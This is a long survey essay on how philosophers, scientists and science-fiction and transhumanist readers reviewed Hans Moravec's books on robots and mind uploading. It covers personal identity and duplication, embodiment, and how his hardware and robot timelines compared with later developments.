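Moravec had been heading towards this conclusion since 1986, when he first defended pattern identity in the essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He reasoned that a mind could move from one processor to another while it was thinking, then imagined rewriting its program in a more efficient form. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss made a similar change to a calculation when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they make fifty pairs, each with a sum of 101, and multiplying to get 5,050. A program rewritten this drastically might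 share no steps with the original, and a thought that had occurred in one place might now appear only as a correlation between distant machines. Moravec said the person would remain intact, because the soul lies "in the mathematical equivalence". He then imagined a person written down in a book, whom a superintelligent reader could bring to life by working out what the person would do next. He asked whether the person's future experiences were not already implicit in the book, even if nobody read it, but said he was "not prepared to take it any further for now".

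Moravec took the idea further in the last chapter of *Robot*. By then he could no longer use the reply about the traffic light, because it requires a machine whose parts cause one another to change in the right way, and an unread book causes nothing. If he had excluded the rock for lacking the right causes, he would also have had to exclude the book, and perhaps some of the rewritten programs.

Moravec also argued in his letters that seemingly incredible consequences do not refute an idea. He wrote that the keys needed to find minds in rocks are far too complicated for anyone to work out, so those minds can never affect people's lives. He pointed out that millions of players already explored worlds that exist only in special interpretations of the movements of particles in a silicon chip. The comparison fails to support his argument because engineers built the chip to change the game's world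 when a player presses a button, and nobody can play a game on a waterfall.

Accepting the conclusion creates problems for Moravec. Holt noticed that there is little reason to spend the future converting the universe into mind if it is mind already. A more serious problem is that the robot surgeon's operation becomes unnecessary. Moravec had written that people are not dead until the last copy of them has been erased. If every rock contains every mind, the patient's pattern exists in rocks before the operation and would survive the loss of the surgeon's computer. Nobody could ever erase the last copy, so the patient needs neither the surgeon nor backup tapes to survive.

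Moravec could reply that friends can talk with a mind in a robot but not with one in gravel. That gives the friends a reason to want the operation but gives the patient none, since her experiences would continue just as well in the gravel.

Moravec also needs to explain why people should expect the next moment to be orderly. If every possible interpretation of every object is equally real, then countless minds share a person's exact memories up to now but will experience chaos in the next moment. Moravec claimed that his view explains why the basic laws of physics are so simple, but their simplicity is surprising if every disorderly interpretation is equally real.

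Moravec's and Searle's views were closer than either might have liked. Searle wrote that computation is "in the eye of the beholder" and inferred that consciousness must be something else. Walker quoted a passage from *Robot* in which Moravec applied the same phrase to minds and worlds, adding that beholders exist only in minds and worlds, so "we live in a circular illusion". Walker remarked that the truth of this depends on whether circular reasoning cancels itself out. McGinn found the last chapter of *Robot* "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec replied that this was not surprising in someone who had rejected the first step of the argument. Putnam, however, had accepted that step for years and gave it up when he saw its consequences.

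### Two people with one past

Suppose Moravec is right about all of this, and the violinist's program is fully conscious. The clinic loads it into two robot bodies, and each wakes up remembering her childhood. If having her pattern is enough to be her, then both robots are the violinist. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so the two robots must be one person. But one could die while the other lived. Philosophers call this the duplication problem. It is the most precise form of the survival objection because it applies even when the copying is perfect.

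The surgeon's gradual procedure does not avoid the problem. The patient's mind still ends up as a program, and Moravec listed the ability to copy that program into other machines as one of the benefits.

He saw the difficulty and answered it by comparing a person to a sentence printed in many books. This amounts to treating a person as what philosophers call a type, like the letter A, rather than a token, like one particular A on this page. A type can have any number of instances without contradiction. But only an instance can burn its hand, and patients facing an operation want to know whether they will be around to feel things afterwards.

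Moravec replied that the robots become two different people once they have had different experiences. In that case they cannot both be the violinist, and since they have equal claims, it is hard to see how either could be. Moravec was willing to accept something like this. By his rule, anyone who changes enough becomes someone else, whether or not they are copied, and he wrote that all development can be seen as "incremental death and new birth". On this view the operation is no worse than growing older, but the promise of personal survival is much less exciting.

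Moravec claimed that destroying a duplicate at the instant of copying kills nobody. That claim would also soon stop applying, because he expected transferred minds to think a thousand times faster than people. A minute after waking, such a mind would have had nearly seventeen hours of experience.

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, had developed a more careful version of this position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He agreed that two duplicates cannot both be the original, but argued that what matters is having someone in the future with the right sort of continuity with one's memories, intentions and character, rather than being identical with that person. One can have this continuity with two people without contradiction. Moravec could have adopted Parfit's view and kept most of his programme, but he would have had to replace the claim "I am preserved" with the claim that preservation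 is less important than people think.

Another possible repair is to say that the violinist survives only if the clinic makes exactly one copy. This removes the contradiction, but then whether the robot in the left room is the violinist depends on whether a technician switched on another robot down the corridor. Whether someone has survived should not depend on events that do not affect them.

Hardly any reviewers of Moravec's books seem to have raised the problem. Leithauser mentioned that copies could be made of copies, but he was interested in mortality and did not ask which copy would be the patient. Walker quoted Moravec's dismissal of people who say that the process "makes only a copy" and did not challenge it. Case did not discuss the problem, and neither did Killheffer in *Books*, a column for *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. In 1986, John McCarthy had suggested, without giving a reason,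 that Moravec might say more about personal identity.

Searle raised the problem of duplicates, but against Kurzweil. He asked which would be the real person if the old body stayed alive after the transfer, and whether a million copies would "all" be him. He also asked which of them would vote, own his house and be married to his wife. Kurzweil replied that his book discussed such legal issues. But a court could decide who owns the house without settling whether the owner is Searle.

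McGinn and Searle both doubted or denied that a program could have a mind, which explains the philosophers' silence on the duplication problem. Someone who thinks a program cannot have a mind has no need to ask whose mind it has. People who accepted strong AI were best placed to press the problem, but most of the reviewers who accepted it enjoyed the book.

### Hayles and the missing body

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to the idea that the mind is a pattern that needs no particular body. She wrote that her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) "began with a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She had been enjoying the variety of robots in *Mind Children* when she reached the passage on downloading human consciousness into a computer.

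According to *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of her book in the journal *Postmodern Culture*, Hayles traced the same idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who suggested in the 1950s that telegraphing a human being was theoretically possible. Moravec's matter transmitter descends from Wiener's telegraph. Moravec introduced it by describing how a fax machine scans a photograph line by line and sends instructions for making a copy. He then asked why the same could not be done with solid objects and people.

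Hayles thought this view depends on a mistaken use of the word "information". In the 1940s the engineer Claude Shannon defined information in terms of probability. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, whether the result comes by telegraph or smoke signal and whether or not anyone cares about it. Shannon deliberately left out meaning and physical form, because telephone engineers need to measure messages without knowing what people will say. About a decade later, in Metanexus' *H-*, an essay on transhumanism, Hayles wrote that people had expanded the definition far beyond its original context and wrongly applied it to consciousness. Because Shannon could ignore the physical form of a message, they came to believe that a mind could exist without a body.

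This may explain why Moravec's claim seemed obvious to so many engineers, but it does not show that the claim is false. Moravec argued that a machine that performs all the functions of a brain has whatever the brain has, not that a mind is a quantity of bits in Shannon's sense. Someone could accept this argument without having heard of Shannon. To refute Moravec's claim, Hayles needed to show that the body contributes something that a machine could not reproduce.

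Hayles's remarks on the Turing test come closer to this. In a passage quoted in the course notes *Katherine Hayles, "How We Became Posthuman"*, she associated the test with "the erasure of embodiment" because it treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols rather than as something people enact in the world they live in. She disliked the test because the judge never has to deal with a body, whereas McGinn objected that it ignores what happens inside the machine.

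Hayles's criticism fits the final stage Moravec imagined much better than it fits the rest of his work. He spent his career on robots that see and move, thought reasoning was a thin layer on top of those older skills, and gave his patient a new body at the end of the operation. Leaving out the body is more characteristic of the kind of artificial intelligence he criticized at the start of *Mind Children*. But in the final stage, as Weiss described it in *Posthuman Pleasures*, an essay on Hayles, the mind moves into cyberspace and gives up even an image of a body, becoming what Moravec called a "truly bodiless mind".

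It also exposes a gap in the operation. Moravec defined a person as the pattern and process in the "head and body", but his surgeon copies only the brain. The rest of the body dies unrecorded, so by Moravec's own definition part of the pattern is lost. Hunger, fear and tiredness all involve hormones and organs outside the skull, and a mind that no longer received signals from the body might soon differ greatly from the original. The surgeon could simulate the body as well, which Hayles's argument does not rule out, but Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed, which he scaled up from the retina to the brain, includes nothing for the rest of the body.

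Hayles's objection differs from the problem of duplication, which arises even if the two violinists are perfect copies, because she doubted that there would be a perfect copy. A 1999 article in Salon made the same criticism of that summer's films, which assumed, like Moravec, that consciousness can pass between material forms "without slippage". It called Hayles's book less naive. In her later essay, Hayles observed that Moravec presents the uploaded mind as seamlessly continuous with the embodied one, and that science-fiction writers had questioned this more closely than transhumanists had. Her example was Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which people who wake up as computer programs find it unbearable and try to kill themselves within fifteen minutes.

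Hayles did not want to return to an older idea of human beings as separate from their machines. The Frailest Thing's *Katherine Hayles on Posthumanism* (2010) quotes her hope that people would come to see pattern and presence as "complementary rather than antagonistic". In 1999 she thought there was still time to influence how people imagined the posthuman future. In the later essay she admitted that she had "naively thought" her argument had dismissed transhumanism once and for all. By then, she wrote, transhumanism had exponentially more adherents than when she made the argument.

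## Scientific and engineering periodicals on hardware, software and dates

Valerie Owen, who ran a management consultancy in Milton Keynes, reviewed *Mind Children* for the journal *Robotica* in 1989. Bonnie Holte Bennett later reviewed *Robot* for *AI Magazine*. *Nature* and *SIAM News*, the newsjournal of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, also covered *Robot*. Moravec's own list, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, includes no reviews from *Science*, *New Scientist* or *American Scientist*, but the list is incomplete and omits Bennett's review.

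### *Nature* and the accelerating curve

John Casti, a mathematician at the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed *Robot* together with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999). He began by noting that about 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. He wrote that if Moravec and Kurzweil were right, humans were nearly finished as the leading intellectual force on Earth.

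According to Casti, both books rest on what Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns. Computer technology builds on its own products, so each advance takes less time than the one before. Casti wrote that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second (MIPS), and that it now took a day to add another million. The comparison makes sense if the computer's price is fixed. A $1,000 machine ran at a few hundred MIPS in 1999, and if its successor a year later was twice as fast, the gain was roughly one MIPS a day.

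Casti thought that anyone who accepted this law had to accept that machines would soon replace people, and he wrote that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely". But his evidence concerned the speed of computers. To conclude that machines would become a new leading intellectual force, he also had to assume that sufficiently fast computers will be intelligent, and he did not discuss that assumption.

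Casti also presented Moravec's argument as more dependent on Kurzweil's than it was. Moravec started from the retina and needed only the price of computing to keep falling for a few decades. That could happen without either a general law about evolutionary processes or the DNA and quantum computers that Kurzweil expected to take over when ordinary chips reached their limits. Casti distanced himself slightly from that prediction, adding "So goes Kurzweil's argument, anyway."

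He was just as brief about whether anyone should want the result. After explaining that people would merge with the machines instead of disappearing, he asked, "Isn't that comforting?" He called immortality in a robot body either a science-fiction nightmare or a utopian fantasy and told readers to choose. He recommended both books.

### The missing program

Moravec compared robots with insects, lizards and people by their processing speed and memory. This comparison estimates how powerful a computer a task needs once somebody knows how to program it, but not how hard the program is to write. Holt thought software was the harder problem, and Penrose doubted that anyone could extrapolate from the retina to parts of the brain that scientists did not understand.

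In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier saw no evidence that computer speeds were rising fast enough to overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He asked whether large programs are unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of something in the nature of software. Better programmers, and perhaps machines, could correct human mistakes, but if the problem is inherent in software, a faster computer would only run the same unmanageable programs faster. Lanier wrote that no question mattered more to the future of mankind if the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had any credibility at all.

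Another computer scientist, David Gelernter, doubted that the mind was software. Software can move from one computer to another, he argued, but one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* also quotes him as saying that nobody will get a computer to think until they have "figured out how to get it to hallucinate". His point about moving minds is true but barely weakens Moravec's case. A program written for one kind of computer will not run on another kind either, until somebody writes a second program that imitates the first machine, and Moravec's surgeon was supposed to do something similar for the patient's brain.

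Moravec answered the software objection mainly with history, which Case retold at length in a review of *Robot* in *SIAM News* in May 2000. In the 1950s the American military had reports, possibly bogus, that the Russians were also pursuing artificial intelligence, and it gave the field's pioneers the biggest computers in existence to avoid falling behind. These ran at about half a MIPS. The field then lost its priority, and researchers had to make do with machines further and further behind the best. Moravec wrote in *Robot* that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those running artificial intelligence programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Many researchers did not mind, because they believed 1 MIPS was enough. When ordinary desktop machines reached tens and then hundreds of MIPS in the 1990s, programs began to read print and transcribe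 speech. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he called a hundredfold increase in available computing power a "major factor" in these successes.

If this history is right, thirty years of disappointment are weak evidence about whether machines can think. By Moravec's reckoning, researchers had been trying to get human abilities out of a computer with less power than an insect. But even if slow computers would have prevented success, it doesn't follow that fast ones will bring it. Researchers' methods had also changed. The speech programs of the 1990s relied on statistics gathered from recordings, which few people in the field had used in 1960, so the improvement was not due to faster machines alone.

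Moravec's other answer was that people could build intelligence without understanding it. Evolution produced minds without any theory of the mind, in small steps that each produced an animal able to survive. He wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that engineers could do the same with robots, and that this path "demands no great theories or insights". According to Case, the process would run ten million times faster with robots, so four stages of about 100 million years each would take ten years apiece.

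That sum gives the length of the schedule but no reason to believe it. Evolution tried its variations on enormous numbers of animals, while a robot company can afford only a few prototypes. The method also requires paying customers for every generation of robots, just as evolution required every ancestor to survive, and Case's account of the market was discouraging. Several dozen small robot companies appeared and vanished in the 1980s. Two of the survivors, Transitions Research Company and Cybermotion, sold perhaps a dozen robots a year at $25,000 each, mostly to research groups. A hospital or warehouse that bought one might get years of good service, but one buyer stopped using its robot after a month because it had blundered down a staircase in a clearly marked "no robot zone". In a transcript of a Stanford symposium held in April 2000, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*,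 a speaker who is apparently Moravec calls this market "extremely anemic" and explains that a specialist had to install each machine.

Case also described Moravec's second way of estimating 100 trillion instructions a second, which starts from memory capacity instead of the retina. The first Macintosh computers all ran at half a MIPS. They seemed very fast with an eighth of a megabyte of memory, sluggish to most users with one megabyte, and plainly slow with four, because people filled the extra memory with bigger programs. Manufacturers settled on about one megabyte for each MIPS, and Moravec thought the same proportion held in nature. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes and so needs 100 million MIPS, the same figure he got from the retina.

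The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A byte per synapse is a guess, and the proportion came from market surveys of what people would pay for in a desktop computer, which has no obvious bearing on a nervous system. Even if both methods are sound, they measure only the size of the machine, and critics who raise the software objection accept that somebody may one day build a machine of that size.

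### Case on sonnets and wages

Case found "little" in the history of artificial intelligence to support the claim that robots would surpass people in poetry, music and business, though he thought Moravec's defence of it worth pondering. He reported that Moravec tries in *Robot* to refute nine arguments that machines can never think. This part of the book reminded Case of the joke about the insomniac dyslexic philosopher who lay awake wondering if there is a Dog. The arguments include Lady Lovelace's, that computers do only what people program them to do, and the argument that people have extrasensory perception, which machines cannot have.

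He was more impressed by examples. Kasparov had described the computer that beat him in words people usually keep for a devious human opponent. Audiences had preferred some computer-composed classical music to the work of most human composers, and a program at Argonne National Laboratory had settled a mathematical conjecture that had been open for more than fifty years. These examples suited readers of *SIAM News*, since a proof is valid whatever produced it.

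Case raised his only real objection to the forecasts jokingly, in his last sentences. Moravec had observed that people who predict the distant future of technology are usually too cautious, and Case suspected that Moravec had "avoided that pitfall with room to spare". He did not say whether he thought the dates were too early or some of the achievements impossible. He probably meant both, since he had just described time travel and a material a trillion times as dense as ordinary matter.

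Case agreed with Moravec about work. He wrote that readers need not believe in robot sonnets to agree that robots will soon run "lights out" factories with no people inside. He thought most human labourers would probably be unemployable "at any wage" well within Moravec's forty years. Poor countries would lose the one advantage most of them had, cheap labour, and factories would move back to where the customers live. Case considered Moravec one of very few people to have foreseen this, and thought the book worth reading for that alone.

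Automating factories would not by itself make people unemployable at any wage. Workers who lose factory jobs can move to jobs that robots do badly, as farm workers once moved to factories. For Case to be right, robots would have to do nearly every paid job for less than it costs to feed a person. That would take something close to the general ability he doubted when he wrote about poetry. Although hardly anyone earns a living from sonnets, plenty of people are paid to calm frightened patients or settle quarrels between neighbours, and he gave no reason to think that robots could do those jobs easily.

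Case did correct Moravec on one point. Moravec pictured the world's workers as a triangle, with many badly paid jobs at the base and a few elite ones at the tip. He expected robots to come in at the bottom and push people upwards until they ran out of room. Case replied that computers were removing jobs from the middle by doing the work of middle managers and skilled production workers. The jobs left were either too complex to automate or too cheap to be worth automating. Economists documented the same pattern over the following decade and named it job polarization. Case's other predictions have been less accurate so far. Twenty-six years after his review, most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. Robots have not brought most manufacturing back to rich customers either, and in recent years factories in China have installed about half of the world's new industrial robots.

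Case accepted the leisure that Moravec promised. He reported that Stone Age villagers worked two to four hours a day and that citizens of the Gulf oil states already lived comfortably on the labour of foreign workers, whose role robots would later fill. The only threat he mentioned was from poorer neighbouring countries that resented the arrangement, and he gave no warning about the machines. He wrote that robots would design their own successors and that how these would look and act was "anyone's guess", before turning to nanotechnology.

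### Did serious periodicals take the claims at face value?

A later essay about this group of books complained that the most serious venues had reviewed them, often favourably, although their claims sounded like science fiction. It cited McGinn, who questioned the authors' views on consciousness but essentially accepted their extraordinary technical claims, and *Scientific American*, which made *Robot* an Editors' Choice.

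Casti's review is a better example than either. Writing in *Nature*, one of the most respected scientific journals in the world, he accepted a forecast of the end of human leadership because computers had been getting faster, and did not ask who would write the programs. The complaint applies only partly to Case, who repeated the megabyte-per-MIPS rule without questioning it but was suspicious of the poets and amused by the later chapters. It does not apply to Penrose and Holt, who also wrote for serious periodicals.

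Oddly, reviewers in periodicals with scientific readers were more trusting. Technical readers respect evidence like a graph of computing power against price, and Moravec had gathered his data carefully. Holt and Lanier spent less time on the graph than on the gap between the last computer plotted on it and a machine that could think.

Raj Reddy, who founded the institute where Moravec worked, was also unconvinced. According to Scientific American, he said that none of the predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil or Bill Joy, a computer scientist alarmed by both of them, would come true, because he did not see society investing billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in artificial intelligence, so Reddy was wrong about the money, though most of it has gone into data centres and comparatively little into robots.

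### The hardware arrived roughly on time

Case read Moravec's chart as showing that $1,000 would buy 100 trillion instructions a second in about 2020, if chips kept improving a little beyond 2012, when he expected the trend to end. The nearest modern equivalent is a graphics card, whose chip does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. The table lists four Nvidia cards, with their speeds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and their launch prices converted to 1998 dollars using the American consumer price index.

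| Card and year | Launch price | Price in 1998 dollars | Trillion operations a second | Trillion operations a second per $1,000 (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti, 2017 | $699 | about $465 | 11 | 24 |
| RTX 3080, 2020 | $699 | about $440 | 30 | 68 |
| RTX 4090, 2022 | $1,599 | about $890 | 83 | 93 |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | $1,999 | about $1,010 | 105 | 104 |

By this count Moravec's chart was off by about five years, which is very good for a forecast of more than twenty years. *Mind Children* did even better. It predicted that a $10,000 computer would run ten trillion instructions a second by about 2028, and a $699 graphics card passed that speed in 2017.

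The count is generous in some ways, because the prices leave out the rest of the computer, Nvidia counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and a graphics card is poor at work that cannot be split into thousands of similar pieces. An ordinary desktop processor, which is what Moravec's readers would have had in mind, could execute a few hundred billion instructions a second in 2020, hundreds of times fewer than the forecast. But the graphics card is the fairer comparison, because Moravec based his estimate on programs that process images, and those split up very well. For the less precise arithmetic that is good enough for many neural networks, the 2020 card already exceeded 100 trillion operations a second.

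Memory did not keep up with processing speed. By the megabyte-per-MIPS rule, the 2025 card should have about 100 million megabytes, but it has 32,000. The missing memory chips would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even at the low prices of early 2025. Either a brain needs much less memory than Moravec thought, or a machine to match one was still far too expensive for a household.

Moravec's figure for the brain is still taken seriously, mainly because nobody has narrowed the range of estimates much. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods, including Moravec's, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, would be enough to match the brain with the right software. A method based on simulating nerve cells gave him a range of 10^13 to 10^17. At the pace Moravec expected, a tenfold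 error changes the date by only a few years. The change is larger at the pace in the table, where value for money rose by only about half between 2020 and 2025.

### What happened to the software

Holt and Lanier were right that the hardware would not be enough, since the 2025 card did not by itself provide a mind. Moravec had allowed for some delay, with his chart putting the hardware at about 2020 and the humanlike robot at about 2040, but he did not say how he knew that twenty years would be enough.

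But his claim that slow computers had limited progress in the field has also held up well. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won a contest to recognize objects in photographs by a wide margin, using a kind of neural network that others had developed in the 1980s. They trained it on two graphics cards and more than a million labelled pictures. The idea had existed for over twenty years before computers were fast enough to show how good it was. Researchers did need new ideas later, among them the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a team at Google published in 2017. Lanier's "unforeseen intellectual achievements" were therefore necessary to some extent, but they were easier to come by than he feared, because researchers with fast machines could try many ideas and keep the few that worked.

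Engineers mostly stopped writing out the steps of intelligent behaviour and got the programs by training networks on enormous quantities of human writing, which Moravec's schedule did not include. Training takes a great deal of computation, and his estimate covered only the computation needed to run a mind. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which is about two hundred times as many.

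The reviewers who thought forty or fifty years too short look mistaken about reasoning by software. By 2026 programs could write other programs, argue a legal case on paper and solve research problems in mathematics, which goes far beyond the Argonne proof that impressed Case. Programs have also improved at poetry. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in *Scientific Reports* that ordinary readers could not reliably tell a language model's poems from those of famous poets, and on average rated the model's higher. The readers were not experts and may have preferred the model's poems because they were easier to understand, so the poems are still some way from Case's "surpassing beauty". None of this settles whether the programs understand anything, the question that divided Searle and Moravec.

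### The robots are late

In *Robot*, Moravec expected machines that could keep a house clean in perhaps 2005. At the Stanford symposium in 2000 he described his plans for vacuuming robots with about 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy, according to notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). iRobot started selling its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, three years ahead of his date, but the Roomba was much simpler than the robots he planned. It had a cheap microchip and no map, and it covered the floor by following walls and changing direction when it hit furniture. iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks had argued for years that robots should react directly to what they sense. Vacuum cleaners that map rooms, as Moravec wanted, became common in the 2010s, but they still clean only floors, and people have to pick up loose items first.

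Driverless cars took longer to develop than the early results suggested. The program that steered a car from Washington to San Diego in 1995 needed its human designer for less than two per cent of the trip. But two per cent of a drive across America is about fifty miles, which a driverless car must also handle. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, twenty-five years later.

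The universal robots are further behind. Moravec predicted four generations at ten-year intervals, ending in 2040, which put the first in about 2010 and the second in about 2020. Nobody could buy a general household robot at either date. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid called Neo at $20,000, and it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Neo is a first-generation product some fifteen years late, and its need for remote operators means it does not really match what Moravec described. He did move his own work out of the laboratory in 2003, when he co-founded Seegrid, which makes vehicles that find their way around warehouses and factories.

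The timeline objection is therefore well supported so far for physical skill, though 2040 is still fourteen years away and companies are training robots with the methods that worked for language. They have less data for robots, because people have written billions of pages that a program can read but have kept no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze a tomato.

Moravec wrongly put reasoning last in his schedule, in the fourth generation, after robots had learned to see, move and handle things as well as animals do. He did this even though he had explained in *Mind Children* why reasoning is easier for a machine than walking across a room. He came much closer in December 2000, when he wrote that if computers soon automated most of people's informational needs, they would "leave untouched a vaster number of essential physical tasks", and construction, repair, cleaning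 and transport would remain in human hands.

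## Science-fiction and transhumanist readers

Tom Easton, the book columnist for *Analog*, reviewed both of Moravec's books in the magazine. *Analog* had published Moravec's case for faster computers in the late 1970s. Author Wars, an online bibliography, lists Easton's review of *Mind Children* in the June 1989 issue.

Easton's review of *Robot* began as a review of an earlier manuscript. Moravec had sent him *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots*, due from Bantam, early enough for a timely review. Easton wrote the review but put it away when Bantam cancelled the book. In April 1997 he learned that another publisher was taking the book on, so he posted the review to a mailing list called psychoceramics under the title *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997). Moravec was still calling the book *Robot, Being* in March 1998. When it came out as *Robot*, Easton reused most of the old review word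 for word in the April installment of his column, *The Reference Library* (Easton, 1999).

Easton thought the ideas were "not terribly strange" to anyone who had grown up on science and science fiction, and he found it curious that *Mind Children* had made some reviewers angry. He wrote that science-fiction readers find such ideas enchanting and others find them terrifying. He did not always find Moravec convincing, but doubted that anyone could do better, since nobody could confidently predict such leaps from the "infantile state of the art". He thought both sides were almost religious, with Moravec having faith in his dreams and his opponents having "faith in tradition", and he inclined towards Moravec. This is unfair to Penrose, whom Easton named among the terrified, because Penrose had offered arguments from mathematics and physics.

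Easton did rewrite one passage. In the *Mind Age* version, most people live in idle bliss while a few adventurous ones take robot bodies and go out into the universe. In 1999 he added that the Exes would have to move fast when they left Earth. He wrote that natural selection "guarantees" that some robots will become predators, eager to absorb the materials, energy and even programs of anything that cannot resist or escape. He called the result a vast and diverse "ecosystem". He recommended the book as a treat.

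Easton did not say why the predators left him calm, but his review suggests some reasons. Their prey would be robots and people who had chosen to leave Earth, while everyone else stayed at home. He also treated the dispute as one about whether machines can think. He listed the nine objections that Moravec answers in *Robot*, and dread appears only in the second, that thinking machines cannot be possible because the consequences would be too dreadful. That is a bad argument, since dreadful things are often possible. The same dread might be a good reason not to build the machines, but Easton did not consider this. He also thought the forecast was largely a matter of faith, and if it is, its details are not very frightening.

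### A rival future

Robert Killheffer (1999), writing in the October/November issue of *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov and argued with anyone who denied that machine minds were feasible. He found Moravec easier to believe than Kurzweil because Moravec knew from his own work how hard it is for robots to move around, and because robots that are useful at every stage of development give people a reason to accept the next stage.

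Killheffer had expected both books to invigorate him. Instead they made him feel as he did when he worked out that he could read 4,000 or 5,000 more books before he died. "No moon colonies? No Mars bases?" he asked. He knew he would not live to see people spread through the galaxy, but he found it hard to accept that they never would. Newcomers to these ideas could compare Moravec's future only with the present, while Killheffer compared it with the future science fiction had promised to humans, which Moravec gave to robots.

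Killheffer was still unsure whether this was mere sentimentality. He leaned towards the view that no species should accept extinction "without a fight", and noted that science fiction nearly always takes that side. But his examples include *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, in which people have reason to fight because machines kill or enslave them. Moravec's machines let people live out their lives on a peaceful Earth, and the stories leave open whether people should resist machines that treat them kindly.

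Killheffer asked both authors, "Why would we want to?", and Moravec could not answer by pointing to the profit in each step. Killheffer thought people might choose not to build the robots, or might make sure the robots did not get "any funny ideas about shoving us out of the driver's seat", though he did not say how.

Even Arthur C. Clarke, science fiction's best-known optimist, had taken both sides on whether people would survive the machines. In the same column, Killheffer reviewed a collection of Clarke's essays. In one from 1962, Clarke wrote that the machine was going to take over and asked why a species should expect to be immortal when no individual is. Ten years later, he imagined people living on an Edenic Earth while the machines' culture developed separately. This is close to the retirement Moravec described, except that Clarke's people do not gradually disappear.

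Reviews in other friendly periodicals added less. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) summarized the book and expressed doubt in only one sentence, reporting that other experts expected human-level computers to take centuries, "if ever". It listed becoming like pets, or animals in a nature preserve, as a possible drawback of an idyllic retirement, and offered the book to members of the magazine's society for $22.95. Moravec's list of reviews has an entry dated 30 March 1999 for *Foresight Update*, the newsletter of a group that promotes nanotechnology. According to Author Wars, Peter Tillman reviewed *Robot* for the webzine *Event Horizon* in April 1999. In a 2023 Goodreads note, he called *Mind Children* "seminal futurology" and said that he had liked *Robot* too.

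### Extropians on the dates

The Extropians hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including death, and debated how to do so on a mailing list. The artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that Moravec was one of their heroes. In a post headed *BOOK*, Greg Burch (1998), a director of the Extropy Institute, had misgivings about the "highly speculative last third" of *Robot* but recommended the rest as history and a survey of the field. He found the basic ideas the same as in *Mind Children*, with more detail on the four generations of robots, and thought the novelist Greg Egan handled the simulations and wormholes more entertainingly.

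In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney (1999) made fun of Moravec's changing dates. He recalled Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children* that a supercomputer costing $10 million would have enough computing power for human-level intelligence before 2010, and that a personal computer costing $1,000 would have it by 2030. Moravec was now predicting human-level machines by 2040. Finney wrote that Moravec had put off the goal by ten to thirty years in about a decade, "not a very encouraging rate of progress". Brian Atkins replied that computing power capable of human-level intelligence is not the same as human-level intelligence.

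Atkins was right, and the hardware forecast had moved earlier, from 2030 to about 2020 on Case's reading of Moravec's chart, even though Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. But Finney's joke still applies to the humanlike robot itself. In the eleven years between the books, Moravec moved its date from about 2028 to 2040, so it was still roughly forty years away.

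Finney also criticized a small model of runaway growth on Moravec's website. Moravec let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for its total computing power. He supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in line with knowledge, so that V = W². People add knowledge at a steady rate, which he set at 1, and computers add it in proportion to their power. This gives

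rate of growth of W = 1 + W²,

and the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2, or about 1.57. Finney objected that knowledge could not go on growing in proportion to computing power. Returns would diminish, and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of the effort.

How much this matters depends on how fast the returns diminish. If computers add knowledge only in proportion to the square root of their power, the rate becomes 1 + W, and knowledge grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, without ever becoming infinite. If their contribution instead grows as the three-quarter power of V, knowledge still becomes infinite, but at time 2.42 or so instead of 1.57. Finney gave no estimate, so his objection shows that the model is unreliable but not that growth would be slow.

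### The commentary of 1998

The best technical criticism from these readers came before *Robot* was published. In March 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom announced the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* to the Extropians in *ANNOUNCEMENT*. The issue contained Moravec's paper "When will computer hardware match the human brain?", in which he argued that AI performance improves at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware. The journal published readers' comments on the paper with Moravec's replies.

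Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, wrote that Moravec's paper had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about the dates. But in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose hardware mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, he argued, dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed it up. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

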